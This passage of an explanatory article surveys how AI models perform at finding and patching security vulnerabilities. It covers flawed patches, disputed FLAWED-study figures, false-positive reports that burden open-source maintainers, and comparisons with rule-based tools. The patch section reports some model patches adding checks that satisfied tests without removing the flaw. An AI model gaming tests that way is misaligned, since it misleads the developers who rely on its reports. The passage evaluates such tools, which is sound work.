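None of these newer tests repeats the renaming experiment, so they give only indirect evidence about names. The model in FLINT accepted a worthless permission check that called the right library, which suggests that a familiar call can still mislead. In 2025, however, Claude Code was not misled by a function called `validate_project_access` that validated nothing. Comments and other text in the code can also sway a model's review.

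A team can test for this weakness by running a tool on its own code from before and after it fixed a few past flaws, and checking whether the tool's output changes. The flaws should be recent, because older ones may be in a model's training data.

### Fixes that break the program or miss the flaw

In Semgrep's experiment, Claude Code sometimes suggested fixes that escaped text the program had already escaped. Such a fix solves no security problem and can corrupt the text a page displays. For example, escaping the company name `Smith & Sons` once turns the ampersand into `&amp;`, which a browser displays as an ampersand. Escaping it again produces `&amp;amp;`. The browser decodes this only once, so visitors see `Smith &amp; Sons`.

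Repairs of real flaws can fail less visibly. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six complicated vulnerabilities that developers had recently fixed. They varied the instructions and how freely the models could test their work, then had both models grade each patch. Some patches closed only one of several routes to the flaw, and others added a check that satisfied the tests without removing the cause.

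1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* puts the number of patches analysed at 6,080. Wheeler, in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, gives the main results:

| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Removed the flaw without materially changing the program's behaviour | 26.0% |
| Left the flaw, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

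The remaining 20% evidently removed the flaw but changed what the program does.

Critics dispute these figures. Wheeler cites a review by the security company Trail of Bits, which found that some prompts contained instructions to apply the wrong fix or not to run tests. According to that review, 86% of the patches it counted (2,634 of 3,067) blocked the exploit supplied with the vulnerability. In *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, Hussain (2026) adds that the study contains arithmetic errors and overlooks earlier research. Trail of Bits has an interest in the dispute because the study criticised patches from a project on which the company partnered with OpenAI.

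The two figures measure different things. A patch can block one exploit and leave another route open. It can also stop a crash without fixing the bug, which benchmarks often miss, according to *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026). The share of complete repairs under sensible instructions is therefore probably below 86%, but it could be well above 26%. Simple flaws should also be easier to repair than the six in the study.

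Running the original exploit against a patch is a useful first check, but a reviewer who knows the program also has to look for other ways to reach the flaw and for changes in behaviour. Mierczuk and colleagues argue that this review can take as much understanding as writing the repair. Their tests cost between two and three dollars per patch, without any human review.

### Reports that cost maintainers time

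A model that reads only the code may lack information about what the code's developers meant to allow. The agents in Semgrep's IDOR tests often reported access to intentionally public data as a vulnerability. In Echo's comparison, GLM-5.3 rated one issue critical, Mythos rated it high, and GPT-5.6 Sol dismissed it as documented behaviour. Echo rated it low severity based on its own tests.

Giving the model that missing information seems to help. The security company Palo Alto Networks told Axios that the model's false-positive rate, presumably the share of its reports that were wrong, was about 30%. The rate fell as the company trained the model on the environment it was searching, though Axios doesn't say by how much.

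Even accurate reports can overwhelm the people who receive them. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives the results of Anthropic's scan of 281 open-source projects, as of May 2026:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate vulnerabilities | 23,019 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 |
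| Fixed in the project's own code | 97 |

Almost 91% of the reviewed candidates were real, but that rate may not apply to the other 21,119 if the firms started with the most promising ones. Checking the rest would take about 8,800 hours, or nearly five years of full-time work, at the 25 minutes per alert that Xiong and Zhang needed. Curl's experience suggests it would take much longer.

The person who runs the model does little of this checking. Searching Echo's three projects with GLM-5.3 cost about $22, while a maintainer can spend hours on each doubtful report. Justin Cappos, a professor who helped design a US government contest for AI security tools, says in NYU Tandon's *Claude Code Security Shows Promise, Not Perfection* that many AI-generated bug reports amount to "a lot of junk". Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, expects maintainers to receive more reports, of widely varying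 quality, as more organisations scan the same open-source software.

Senders can reduce maintainers' work by testing a finding before they report it. Echo's tests showed that 24 of the 55 issues the model had rated severe were harmless or less serious, so maintainers would have received many fewer false emergencies.

### How the errors of rules differ

Rules also produce plenty of false alarms, but many of them share a single cause. In Li, Jiang and colleagues' study, CodeQL flagged 6,345 places where the multimedia software GPAC might use a null pointer, which refers to nothing. Of these warnings, 4,827 arose because GPAC's developers don't check the results of certain functions that never return a null pointer when the project uses them as intended. Once a developer understands one of these warnings, a change to the query could remove all 4,827 from this scan and every later one.

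Claude Code produced fewer false warnings in the same study (103), but correcting one doesn't reliably prevent another. A team can record the correction for future runs, but the model may fail to apply it or may apply it where it doesn't belong.

A rule-based tool also misses the same flaws each time it runs the same queries on the same code. CodeQL found none of the 25 C and C++ flaws in which a program uses memory after freeing it. An agent might find a flaw on a second run that it missed on the first. But a team can read a rule set to learn which kinds of flaw it covers, whereas it can learn what an agent examined only if the agent's tool calls are logged.
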